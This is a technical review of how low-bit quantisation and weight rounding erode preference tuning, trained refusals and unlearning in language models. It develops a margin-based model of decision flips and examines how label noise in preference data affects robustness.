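Yuan and Yuan also prove that training leaves a block's 4-bit values unchanged under certain conditions. Each training step must be small enough to freeze the larger weights, and the range of values that the format rounds to zero must be wide enough to contain every weight that can still move. The proof also assumes no double quantisation, because it needs each block's scale to depend only on that block's largest weight, and double quantisation makes the stored scale depend on other blocks too. The result would probably extend to double quantisation if the largest weight in every block stayed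 frozen, since all the scales would then be the same before and after training, but this is an inference that the proof doesn't cover.

The theorem guarantees little by itself, because its conditions held for only 2.5% of NF4 blocks in one NPO run on a 1-billion-parameter model. Yet 89% of the blocks came out unchanged, compared with 21% when training used stochastic rounding. The same runs directly test the averaging argument. Measured along the direction of the original update, 66% of the change survived NF4 when the weights had frozen and 99.9% when they had not.

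Freezing also occurs outside unlearning. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, found that training robot-control models without a master copy lost at least 79% of the updates to bfloat16 weights. For one model at its default learning rate, adding a 32-bit master copy raised the success rate from 89.0% to 97.7%. The training loss fell with or without the copy, so a developer watching it could easily have missed the problem.

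### Adapters that disappear when merged

Merging an adapter can lose small updates even if training stored them precisely. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (November 2026) described a LoRA adapter for the 120-billion-parameter model Nemotron-3.5. They wanted to correct a few of the model's coding habits without affecting anything else, so they kept the adapter's contribution very small. The median change to a weight was 1.5% of the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values.

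The base weights were already bfloat16 values, so rounding erased any change smaller than half the gap to the next value. Only 2.6% of the changes were large enough to move a weight. Merging the update into the base weights lost 66% of its norm, a measure of its overall size. Merging it into NVIDIA's compressed release of the same model, which mixes 8-bit and 4-bit weights, lost 93% and changed none of the 4-bit weights.

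Rounding to bfloat16 changed the update's direction as well as its size. The cosine similarity between what remained and the trained update was about 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Multiplying that by the 34% of the norm that survived suggests that only about 9% of the update remained in the direction that training had chosen. Sandha and colleagues therefore reject the idea that rounding merely adds unbiased noise. Which weights move depends mostly on how small they are, not on how much they matter to the behaviour.

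The loss also reduced performance. An ordinary adapter trained on the same data lost most of its benchmark gain after merging. Sandha and colleagues avoided this by rounding the merged weights at every training step, so that training optimised the part of the update that would survive rounding. Their bfloat16 release scored 69.1 on a test of coding in a terminal, up from 60.7 for the base model.

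An adapter this small is an extreme case. The share of its norm that survived merging in bfloat16 rose from 7% after five training steps to 38% by the end, as the update grew. Merging into a base model that is already in 4 bits adds the update to weights in the middle of their cells, the worst starting point for surviving another rounding. Merging into a 16-bit base and then quantising loses part of the update in bfloat16, but the 4-bit rounding can preserve the average of the rest. Keeping QLoRA adapters separate avoids both losses.

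### Is preference tuning at risk?

The closest test measured refusals in a model trained by supervised fine-tuning rather than on preference pairs. Yuan and Yuan trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to refuse unsafe requests, using a mix of 400 unsafe and 400 ordinary requests, then tested it on 100 new unsafe ones. The table shows the share of these it refused, averaged over three training runs.

| How training stored the weights | Unquantised | FP4 | NF4 | MXFP4 |
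|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16, nearest value | 99.0% | 48.3% | 96.7% | 85.7% |
| bfloat16, stochastic rounding | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| 32-bit master copy | 99.0% | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.0% |

Quantisation can therefore remove a trained refusal if the weights froze during training, but how much of the refusal is lost depends heavily on the 4-bit format. The models in this test had learned a stock refusal more than any judgement about harm. Before quantisation, they also refused 93–98% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

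We can only infer whether the same could happen to a preference-tuned model from how developers train such models. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives a DPO recipe for Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The peak learning rate is 0.0000005, a twentieth of the rate in the unlearning runs. Training calculates in bfloat16 and uses DeepSpeed Stage 3, a system for splitting training across processors. In the unlearning code that Yuan and Yuan audited, this setting supplies a 32-bit master copy of the weights, so Tulu's weights should not freeze in the same way.

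The released Tulu 3 model supports this inference. At such a low learning rate, training without a master copy could change only weights within about 0.0002 of zero. About a quarter of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B, on which Tulu 3 is built, are within 0.004 of zero. If they are spread evenly in that range, around 1.6% of all weights could change. DPO changed 24% of the released model's weights. Even if every step were ten times the learning rate, a cautious upper limit for Adam, only about 12% could have changed. A developer who trained without a master copy would probably notice, because the model would barely learn the preferences even at 16 bits.

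A master copy does not remove the risk entirely, because developers usually publish the finished model in bfloat16. Any weight whose total change is less than half the gap between adjacent bfloat16 values then rounds back to its old value. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of bfloat16 weights stay the same from one step of reinforcement learning to the next, while the master copy keeps accumulating changes. More weights have changed by the end of training. Mukherjee and colleagues compared ten released models with their versions from before DPO, PPO or a related method, and found 69–96% of the weights effectively unchanged.

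Those unchanged weights do not by themselves mean that a 4-bit copy loses alignment, because the 16-bit model that the developer tests has them too and still behaves as intended. The risk depends on whether the surviving changes are concentrated near zero.

Mukherjee and colleagues do not report how many of the changed weights are close to zero, but their counts allow a partial estimate. In bfloat16, a weight can change by 0.00001 or less only if it is within about 0.002 of zero. Changes that small occurred in 22% of the changed weights in the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 and 62% in the 70-billion-parameter version, so at least those shares are close to zero, where a format such as FP4 could erase the changes. The changes might still survive if the other weights in their blocks are also small, because the gaps between 4-bit values shrink with the largest weight in the block. This may be why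 Yuan and Yuan found no severe rebound in Zephyr-7B, although 80% of the weights in the layers they trained were within 0.004 of zero.

Some preference-tuned models have little of this sparsity. DPO left only 7.7% of the weights unchanged in Zephyr-7B-beta. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, arguing that responses unlike the model's own require larger changes. Miahi and Belilovsky place more emphasis on the learning rate and bfloat16's limited precision. Both could be right, since a weight changes only if the data pushes it consistently and the steps are large enough to add up to half the gap between adjacent bfloat16 values.

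Erasure is unlikely to be the main reason 4-bit copies change their refusals. If rounding mostly returned a model to its untuned state, 4-bit copies should refuse less often, yet Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B refused more. Common settings of the calibrated methods also appear less dangerous than the original unlearning result suggested. In one run with frozen weights, Yuan and Yuan found that GPTQ raised the recitation score by 10.1 points with one scale per channel, but by only 2.1 with one scale per group of 128 weights. However, Kadadekar's eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies all refused less than their baselines, so erasure may have contributed there.

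Researchers could answer this question for Tulu 3 without generating any text, because the models from before and after DPO are both public. They could quantise both models in the same way, subtract one set of weights from the other, and measure how much of the original DPO update remains in the difference.

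## Do weakly held preferences break first?

According to the margin account, rounding errors mostly overturn decisions that were already close. Better preference data or a more accurate reward model could therefore help a quantised copy keep its alignment by giving preferred responses a larger margin before rounding.

### The probability of a flip

Let $m$ be a model's score for refusing a request minus its score for complying, so that it refuses when $m$ is positive. Rounding changes the margin to $m + \varepsilon$. A refusal flips when $\varepsilon$ is below $-m$. If $\varepsilon$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

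$$P(\text{flip}) = P(\varepsilon < -m) = P\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma} < -\frac{m}{\sigma}\right) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. When the model complies, $m$ is negative and the same argument applies in reverse, so the general formula is $\Phi(-|m|/\sigma)$.

With $\sigma = 1$, a decision with a margin of 2 flips about 2% of the time, one with a margin of 0.5 flips 31% of the time, and an exact tie flips half the time. Doubling $\sigma$ raises the first two rates to 16% and 40%. Xu and colleagues derived the same formula for refusals under a quantised attention cache. They assumed that a model refuses when a weighted sum of its activations exceeds a threshold, and defined the margin as the excess over that threshold.

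A refusal rate does not measure these margins. If two models each refuse 95% of harmful requests at 16 bits, a safety test would rate them equal, even if one always refuses with a margin of 1 and the other with a margin of 3. At $\sigma = 1$, rounding would overturn 16% of the first model's refusals and 0.1% of the second's.

### One changed word

In 2024, Lee and colleagues described an earlier form of this idea, token flipping, to explain why quantised chat models wrote worse answers than their benchmark scores suggested. Their 4-bit model gave most tokens nearly the same probabilities as the original model did, but its text diverged at the few points where the two most probable tokens were almost tied.

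Lee and colleagues then measured how much a single changed token matters. For 1,000 instructions, they found the point where the 4-bit text first diverged from the original. Three things can alter the rest of the reply: the changed token, errors already stored in the attention cache, and new errors at each later step. They tested all eight combinations and compared the results with the original. The changed token had by far the largest effect. AWQ reduced the other two effects, but the changed token's effect was still the largest. They went on to use a version of DPO as a repair.

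Small chances of a flip add up over a long reply. If each token has a 1% chance of changing, a reply of 100 tokens stays identical only 37% of the time. This helps explain why Kaya's 8-bit copies rarely reproduced their originals' replies word for word. Most of these changes are harmless, because a model can give the same advice in different words. A refusal is most at risk when the top candidates for one of its first few tokens are nearly tied.

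### Near-ties do flip most often

Some of the closest checks of the formula come from diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens of a reply at once instead of writing from left to right. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) recorded about 200,000 token choices by two such models, LLaDA and Dream, with weights and activations quantised to 4 bits. Choices with a margin below 0.1 flipped 47% of the time in LLaDA and 51% in Dream, close to what the formula predicts for near-ties. Across all margins, the formula differed from the observed flip rates by an average of 0.1 percentage points for LLaDA and 0.8 for Dream. The researchers fitted $\sigma$ to the same data, which makes a good match easier, but adjusting that one number could not have made a curve of the wrong shape fit this closely.

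The pattern also appears at 8 bits. *Chinese Decision* (2026) took three models that choose among fixed options and compared each with its 8-bit copy on 307,900 decisions. About 99% of the choices stayed the same. Agreement was lowest, at about 97%, on questions that ask for a score, where neighbouring scores often have similar probabilities.

For social bias, Hua and colleagues measured uncertainty as entropy, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means an even split among the options. Quantisation flipped 10–20% of responses with uncertainty above 0.66 and, on most datasets, less than 2% of those below 0.33. On SocialStigmaQA, a dataset about stigmatised groups, the models chose "cannot answer" with near certainty, and fewer than 1% of their responses flipped. A model's tendency to decline to judge can therefore survive quantisation. On BBQ, where the models gave "unknown" almost no probability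 and were often uncertain between the other two options, 21% of the high-uncertainty responses flipped.

Margins also depend on how familiar the input is. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) compressed Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that reads a text and a question and chooses one of several named options. Rounding to 4 bits changed 4.3% of its decisions on items like its training data and 21.4% on questions from public benchmarks. Margins were below 1 on 4% of the familiar items and 59% of the benchmark questions. A chat model could likewise refuse familiar kinds of harmful request by a wide margin and unfamiliar ones by a narrow margin, so it would matter which kinds the preference data covered. But Laya answered only 37% of the benchmark questions correctly, so many of its narrow margins came from not knowing the answer, and a model can recognise an unfamiliar request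 as harmful more easily than Laya could answer those questions.

A narrow margin also limits what a flip is likely to produce. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) studied AI agents that call software tools and found that the quantised agents' errors closely matched the originals' errors, with a correlation of 0.97. Only 0.18% of the errors were new. It attributes this to flips that promote the runner-up, which is often an error the original already made occasionally. It argues that a model's failure rate at 16 bits therefore indicates how much quantisation will harm it.

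For refusals, that argument works better with sampled replies than with greedy ones. Suppose the model chooses between a refusing and a compliant opening token, and the margin is the difference in their log-probabilities. Greedy decoding refuses whether the margin is 1 or 3, but sampling at a temperature of 1 picks the compliant opening 27% of the time at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. Repeated sampling from the original model could therefore reveal weak refusals before quantisation.

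### Noise, shrinkage or a downward shift

The formula assumes that rounding raises a margin as often as it lowers it. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama proposed a different pattern in August 2026, in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. As Khan and Tiwari describe it, the margin after quantisation is roughly

$$m' \approx c\,m + b$$

where $m$ is the lead of the option that the original chose, and $c$ is usually below 1. The fitted line predicts flip rates for sixteen language models. Kaya also cites the study as evidence that quantisation shrinks margins instead of adding random noise, and that it affects some kinds of decision more than others.

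Shrinkage alone cannot flip a decision. Reducing a margin of 0.5 by 20% leaves 0.4, which is still positive. But noise or a downward shift (a negative $b$) can more easily reverse the smaller margin. The table shows the chance of a flip when noise with $\sigma = 1$ acts alone or together with either shrinkage or a downward shift.

| Effect of rounding | Margin of 2 | Margin of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
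| Noise alone | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| 20% shrinkage and noise | 5.5% | 34.5% |
| Downward shift of 0.5 and noise | 6.7% | 50.0% |

Shrinkage more than doubles the risk at a margin of 2 but raises it only slightly at 0.5. If Wu and colleagues are right, quantisation removes some of the protection a strong preference would otherwise have.

Khan and Tiwari tested the proposal on Laya and found a downward shift instead. They fitted the line to half of their items and used it to predict flips in the other half, coming within 1.3 points of the observed flip rates. The slope $c$ stayed between 0.95 and 1.01 at every precision from 8 bits to 3. The shift was negligible at 8 bits, −0.43 at 4 bits and −1.23 at 3 bits, while the standard deviation of the remaining noise was 0.14, 1.30 and 2.47 at the same precisions. A large original margin gives less protection as the noise grows. In a random pair of one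 flipped and one unflipped item, the flipped item had the smaller original margin 91% of the time at 4 bits, but only 78% at 3 bits.

Part of this downward shift may come from having several options. Suppose the leading option scores 2 and two rivals each score 1. If noise independently moves each rival up or down by 1 with equal probability, at least one reaches 2 in three cases out of four. The best rival then averages 1.5, and the average margin falls from 1 to 0.5, even though no option's average score has changed. Khan and Tiwari measured the leader against whichever rival was strongest after compression, so their results would include this effect.

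Felicio's *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) avoided this problem by tracking the gap between the same two leading tokens. In the median comparison, compression lowered the gap in 50.4% of near-ties, almost exactly as often as it raised it. This fits zero-mean noise well, but it does not rule out shrinkage at larger margins. Shrinking a margin of 0.5 by 10% moves it by only 0.05, which noise would easily hide. Lee and colleagues found that the top token's average lead over the second was smaller at 4 bits. *HiFA4* (2026) also found smaller margins on questions that the model still answered correctly, though it reduced the precision of the attention calculation, not the weights.

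Felicio's study covered 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. For small disturbances, it gives the approximation

$$\text{flip rate} \approx \frac{\rho_0\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta m|}{2}$$

where $\rho_0$ is the density of margins near zero and $\Delta m$ is the change in a margin. The factor of one half appears because only changes towards the rival can cause a flip. If $\rho_0$ is 0.1 per unit of margin and the average change is 0.8, about 4% of decisions flip. A model with half as many near-ties would have half as many flips, even if rounding disturbed it just as much.

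Felicio also found that flips rise roughly with the square root of the KL divergence between the original's predictions and the copy's, which fits the small added loss from Kaya's half-size errors. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, is a more direct guide to the number of flips. In the median copy, the share of tokens that flipped was 1.05 times the total variation, so a total variation of 3% meant that about 3% of next-token choices changed.

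### Flips that random noise does not predict

For refusals, Razan and Shivam made the most direct comparison in *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips under Post-Training Quantization* (2026). According to Kaya, they compared real 4-bit rounding errors with random weight noise and measured margins at the first token of the reply. The refusals that broke were those with the smallest margins at 16 bits, but random noise predicted too few flips. Margins can therefore help rank refusals by risk even when the formula underestimates how many a given quantised copy will lose.

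Some flips also occur at large margins. *The Vulnerability Window* found that nearly all flips in quantised reward models came from small margins, but the formula failed in two of six settings where a chat model judged pairs of responses. With simple 4-bit rounding, Qwen2.5-3B changed 37.6% of its judgements, whereas the formula predicted 23.6%. The judges flipped some decisions with margins of three to five times $\sigma$, where the formula gives a flip probability of about 0.1% or less.

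One possible reason is that $\sigma$ differs between inputs. Chang and colleagues found that different quantisation methods make large errors on the same text, and that the size of the original model's internal activations helps to predict where. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 for 90% of prompts and 2 for the rest. Using the overall $\sigma$ of 0.79 for every prompt, a preference with a margin of 3 would have a 0.007% chance of flipping. The true average is 0.67%, roughly 90 times as high, and nearly all the flips come from the prompts with the larger $\sigma$. A strongly held refusal can therefore break before a weakly held one if its prompt produces much larger errors.

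Even without a consistent shift in one direction, zero-mean noise can cause a net loss of refusals if a model has more refusals than compliant replies near the boundary. If a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and every decision has a margin equal to $\sigma$, noise turns about 15 refusals into compliance and about one compliant reply into a refusal, so the refusal rate falls to 81%. This effect cannot explain Kaya's two shifts, because random errors of the same size produced almost no net change on average.

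The formula treats the error on each prompt as an independent draw, but every prompt passes through the same rounded weights. A more realistic version for prompt $i$ is

$$\varepsilon_i = s + \eta_i$$

where $s$ is a push that similar prompts share within one copy, and $\eta_i$ varies from prompt to prompt. Across many copies $s$ might average zero, while in any one of them it favours either refusal or compliance. If $s$ is −0.5 and the density of margins near the boundary is 0.1, about 5% of prompts move from refusal to compliance on balance. Reversing the rounding errors would reverse $s$, which fits Kaya's mirror-image results, although the experiment did not measure $s$ separately from $\eta_i$. Larger margins would reduce the harm from such a push, but they would not indicate its direction.

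### Changing the margins through training

Difficult questions could produce both small margins and large errors, so a correlation between uncertainty and flips does not prove that uncertainty causes them. In *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen therefore used preference tuning to make responses less certain before quantisation, and more of them flipped afterwards. They present this as a controlled intervention on the cause. The experiment shows that preference training can make a model's behaviour less stable under rounding, but it did not vary the quality of the labels, so it does not show that cleaner data would make the behaviour more stable.

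Training that makes a model more confident does not necessarily protect its preferences from flipping, either. The chance of a flip depends on $|m|/\sigma$, and training can increase both $|m|$ and $\sigma$. For example, doubling every weight in the final layer doubles all the margins, but it also doubles that layer's rounding errors and the effect of errors from earlier layers. The model then appears more confident at 16 bits but flips just as often when quantised to 4. A comparison of two preference datasets or reward models therefore needs to measure how far quantisation moves the tuned models' margins, as well as how large those margins were beforehand.

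## Does the quality of the preference data matter?

No published study appears to have trained models on preference data of differing quality, quantised them and compared how much alignment each lost. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) came close in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*. They flipped 40% of the labels in a multilingual dialogue dataset, then trained adapters on quantised models with 8 and 12 billion parameters. But they quantised only to save memory, used one noise level in that experiment and ran no 16-bit version, so their DPO win rates of 58% and 60% don't measure how much alignment was lost through quantisation.

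Preference data is also different from the text that some methods use during quantisation. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) found that text from different sources worked about equally well for restoring a 4-bit model's scores in mathematics and coding. That result doesn't bear on how the model learned its preferences.

### One preference, taught in two ways

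The nearest controlled evidence comes from Masud and Shefa, who in November 2026 used two methods to give Qwen2.5-7B a preference for pandas and then quantised the resulting models. In the indirect method, a copy of the model instructed to prefer pandas continued 30,000 sequences of numbers, and a second copy, the student, trained on 7,500 of the resulting lists. None of these lists contains the word "panda", yet the student acquired the preference, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. In the explicit method, the panda-preferring copy answered 30,000 ordinary instructions, and the student trained on 7,500 replies that mentioned pandas.

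Masud and Shefa asked each student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways and recorded the average probability that the answer began with "panda". They did the same with control models, whose number sequences came from a copy without the panda instruction. A student's net strength is its probability minus the controls' average at the same precision. At 16 bits the controls averaged 17.3%, so an indirectly taught student with a probability of 53.1% had a net strength of 35.8 percentage points.

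They compared two 4-bit formats that need no calibration text, NF4 and HQQ (half-quadratic quantisation). Both quantised the same layers in groups of 64 weights, and the overall size of their rounding errors differed by only about 4%. Each cell below gives results for two training runs, with net strengths relative to 16 bits.

| Precision | Net strength, taught by numbers | Net strength, taught explicitly | "Panda" answers, taught by numbers | "Panda" answers, taught explicitly |
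|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 53.1%, 55.8% | 50.8%, 51.2% |
| 8-bit HQQ | 1.10, 1.03 | 1.03, 1.03 | 56.5%, 56.9% | 51.6%, 52.1% |
| 4-bit HQQ | 1.23, 1.30 | 0.99, 1.02 | 60.9%, 66.9% | 50.0%, 51.6% |
| 4-bit NF4 | 0.27, 0.30 | 1.04, 0.98 | 27.9%, 29.5% | 53.0%, 51.3% |

Erasure of the training change cannot explain the collapse under NF4. Masud and Shefa quantised the base model and the indirectly taught students in the same way, subtracted one set of weights from the other, and measured how much of the original training change remained along its own direction. HQQ preserved 99.8% of it and NF4 preserved 99.4%. This agrees with the averaging argument for ordinary 16-bit models, but it also shows that a change in the weights can survive almost intact while the behaviour it produced loses 70% of its strength.

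The strength of the preference at 16 bits doesn't explain the difference either, because both kinds of student started at nearly the same level. Under NF4, the average odds of a "panda" answer fell from about 1.2 to 0.4 for the indirectly taught students and barely moved for the others. In the terms of the flip formula, the two groups had similar margins, but quantisation caused larger errors in those of the indirectly taught students. A developer could not have predicted the drop by comparing the 16-bit preferences alone.

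The explicit preference was less secure than the table suggests. Its net strength varied about a fifth as much as the indirect preference's across the quantised copies, including one in which HQQ also rounded the output layer. Masud and Shefa also applied HQQ's errors unchanged, reversed and shuffled in four different ways. Across these six arrangements, the explicit preference ranged from 0.64 to 1.19 and the indirect one from 0.22 to 1.58, so the explicit preference's range was closer to two-fifths as wide. An unfavourable arrangement of errors could still remove a third of an explicitly taught preference.

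This experiment tested how data teaches a preference. It didn't test the effect of label accuracy, because neither dataset contained preference pairs. Both datasets conveyed the same preference from the same source, but one stated it in the text and the other conveyed it through statistical traces. Something similar might happen in preference tuning. One dataset might teach refusal through clear refusals of harmful requests, another only as a side effect of choosing cautious-sounding answers, and the two models might refuse equally often at 16 bits. This is speculation based on one model and one harmless preference.

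The indirect students also trained for much longer. Explicit text raised the preference to 98% within 20 steps, so Masud and Shefa used the explicit-text students from step 9, but they trained the indirect students for 342 steps. They acknowledge that larger weight changes, rather than subliminal learning itself, could have made the indirect preference fragile.

### What wrong labels do at 16 bits

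Gao, Alon and Metzler's *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) is the usual reference on label noise. They treated an 11-billion-parameter reward model's preferences as the truth and corrupted 5–50% of the labels, so they knew which ones were wrong. They then used DPO on these labels to tune a 770-million-parameter model for summarising posts and for dialogue.

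Below 30% label noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the tuned model's win rate against the untuned model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20–30 points. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the tuned model won more than half of its comparisons, and only completely random labels made tuning harmful. A stronger KL penalty did not help, but discarding the pairs with the least certain labels helped with some kinds of noise.

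Gao and colleagues found little difference between the effects of random flips, mistakes concentrated on close calls, and the errors of an imperfect reward model. Later work suggests that the pattern of errors matters more when the wrong labels all favour some surface feature. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH, Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues. Without added noise, the model ordered 63.3% of test pairs correctly. Flipping labels at random lowered this to 62.3% when 10% were flipped and 57.0% when 40% were. But flipping 10% in a way that systematically favoured shorter responses lowered accuracy to 51.7%, hardly better than guessing.

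A model's tolerance of noise also depends on how distinct its internal representations of the alternatives are. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements about particular behaviours. The model's representations of the two sides were far apart for "willingness to make acausal trades" and much closer for "desire to remove safety precautions". Accuracy on the safety behaviour fell sooner as noise rose. Two behaviours are too few to establish that safety preferences are unusually vulnerable, but they show that the same noise rate can harm some preferences more than others.

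In the same paper's theory, the number of examples needed for data that is hard to separate grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, where $\eta$ is the share of flipped labels. By that scaling, training with 20% of labels flipped takes 2.8 times as much data as training with clean labels, and 40% takes 25 times as much. A model trained on a large noisy dataset can therefore pick the right response as often as one trained on a small clean dataset.

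Estimates of the noise in real data vary widely. Gao and colleagues collected figures of roughly 20–40% from earlier work, and Fujisawa and colleagues estimated about 25% for HH. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 6.1% for UltraFeedback, a popular general dataset, and 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The gap must come partly from the datasets and partly from how each study defined a wrong label, since none could observe the true labels directly.

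For refusals, the location of the noise may matter more than its amount. Fujisawa and colleagues found that in the HH pairs their method flagged, both responses often supplied information that a model should refuse to give, which led to inconsistent rankings. Swapping the label would not fix such a pair, because neither response is a refusal. Removing the flagged pairs improved the win rate of every training method they tried.

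The source of the responses also matters, even when the labels are correct. In *More is Less* (2025), DPO on pairs of the model's own answers, ranked by a reward model, produced a safer model than DPO on pairs that combined a GPT-4o answer with one of the model's own. A simple classifier had more trouble telling chosen from rejected answers in the self-generated pairs, and the paper suggests that this similarity forced the model to learn finer distinctions relevant to safety. Distinct alternatives may therefore protect against noise only when they differ in substance rather than just style.

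Poor data can do damage even before preference tuning. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), training on poorer responses in the supervised stage lowered the reward the model reached after DPO, even though the preference pairs were the same.

### From wrong labels to flips

Most of these studies count how often a model picks or writes the better response. Such counts can stay high while margins shrink, and the margin is what the flip formula uses. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, show how far they should shrink. Suppose a fraction $p$ of annotators truly prefer one response, and a random share $\eta$ of the recorded labels are then flipped. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly gives the response a preference probability of

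$$q = (1-\eta)\,p + \eta\,(1-p)$$

The same holds for DPO's implicit reward, as *ROPO* (2024) had also proved. Under Bradley-Terry the margin is the log-odds of that probability, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$.

Label noise shrinks the margin by which a model prefers one response to another, so rounding is more likely to reverse the preference. If 95% of annotators prefer a response, its margin with clean labels is $\log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the fitted probability is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, and the margin falls to $\log(0.77/0.23) = 1.21$. If rounding then adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the margin, the chance that the preference reverses is about 0.2% with clean labels and 11% with noisy ones.

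| Flipped labels | Fitted probability | Margin | Chance of a flip after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.86 | 1.82 | 3.5% |
| 20% | 0.77 | 1.21 | 11% |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.75 | 23% |
| 40% | 0.59 | 0.36 | 36% |

All five models rank the right response higher before rounding, so a 16-bit test that checked only the order would score them equally. Randomly flipping fewer than half the labels never reverses the fitted order, which helps explain why moderate noise did limited harm in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

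Label noise also limits how large any margin can be. With 20% of labels reversed, even a response that every annotator prefers has a margin of at most $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$, which gives an 8% chance of a flip. The chance of a flip rises proportionally more for strong preferences. The same noise raises it from 0.2% to 11% for a strong preference, and from 20% to 31% for one that 70% of annotators share, which starts with a margin of 0.85. If refusing dangerous requests is among the clearest preferences in a dataset, it is also among those that label noise weakens most.

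Published noise estimates imply very different flip rates for real datasets. The response that 95% prefer would flip about 0.3% of the time with the 1.4% noise estimated for PKU-SafeRLHF, and about 17% of the time with the 25% estimated for HH.

Nobody has tested this prediction, though there is separate evidence for each half of it. The mathematics links label noise to margins, and Hua, Lotfi and Chen linked margins to flips in an experiment where they made a model less certain before quantising it. Combining the two links requires several further assumptions.

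### Where the prediction could fail

The formula assumes that wrong labels are spread evenly over all pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that real noise is concentrated in complex or ambiguous prompts. If obvious cases had only 2% noise, the response that 95% prefer would keep a margin of 2.62, and the model's preference for it would flip 0.4% of the time, however bad the labels were elsewhere. Biased labels, such as those favouring short responses, would also break the assumption, but they could do more harm than the formula predicts because they can teach the model to rank the worse response higher.

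Some disputed pairs have no right order. *PLC-DPO* lets training treat each pair as correct, reversed or a tie, and for ties it discourages a large margin in either direction. It achieved an average win rate of 60.5% against ordinary DPO, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. When two answers are equally good, a small margin is the right result and a flip is harmless, so counting every flip would overstate the harm from ambiguous data.

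Another assumption is that training fits the average of the noisy labels. Developers usually train for only a few passes over the data, so the margins may not reach their fitted values. A large model can also memorise individual wrong labels, and its margins on new prompts then depend on how it generalises from them. For this reason, Im and Li analyse training that stops after a limited number of steps, but their guarantee covers the order of the responses, not the size of the margin.

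The units are uncertain as well. DPO scales its margins by $\beta$, so at $\beta = 0.1$ margins of 2.94 and 1.21 correspond to log-probability differences of 29.4 and 12.1 over the whole response. But a refusal usually depends on the first few tokens, and nobody knows how much of the difference falls there. The noise scale of 1 is also just a convenient choice. At a scale of 0.3, both margins would flip less than 0.01% of the time, while at 3 they would flip 16% and 34% of the time. If the prediction holds at all, label noise should matter little at 8 bits and most at the lowest precisions.

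The calculation also assumes that both models have the same rounding noise, although results from Masud and Shefa's student models show that training can change how far rounding moves a preference. Cho and colleagues offer a partial test using label noise, in which they flipped 20% of the labels. During training, they briefly moved the model's weights a short distance in the direction that most reduces a batch's average margin, and recorded how far each pair's margin fell. Among the fifth of pairs whose margins fell most, 30.1% had flipped labels, compared with 16.9% among the fifth whose margins fell least.

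The link between wrong labels and fragile margins does not clearly support the prediction, because the recorded margin of a flipped pair favours the worse response. When that margin collapses, the model loses a preference it should not have learned. Rounding might also collapse such margins and so undo some of the harm caused by label noise. *Fighting over-fitting with quantization for learning deep neural networks on noisy labels* (2023) reports a similar benefit in image classifiers, where quantisation limited overfitting to wrong labels. Rounding errors are only loosely comparable to the perturbations used by Cho and colleagues, which were chosen to be in the most damaging direction for the batch.

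Another result from the same study suggests that better data does not always produce larger margins. Cho and colleagues ranked pairs by this fragility before preference tuning, then trained separate models on the most stable 70% and the most fragile 70%. The stable pairs gave higher accuracy on held-out data (74.7% against 72.6%) but a smaller average margin (0.121 against 0.133), so choosing between the datasets by margin alone would have led a developer to the less accurate model. The fragile pairs also moved the model further from its starting point.

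The only hint that training on cleaner data helps a model withstand quantisation comes from models that match images with text. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) reports that quantisation improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, in models pre-trained on curated data, and worsened it in models pre-trained on noisy web data. This is only a correlation, and the models may differ in other respects. It also concerns pre-training data, which is very different from preference labels.

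### The learning rate as a rival explanation

Two models trained on different data often differ in their training schedule too, and the schedule alone can change how much rounding damages a model. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, quantised hundreds of intermediate versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from 4-bit rounding stayed roughly level through trillions of tokens of training at a constant learning rate, then rose sharply once the rate began to fall towards the end.

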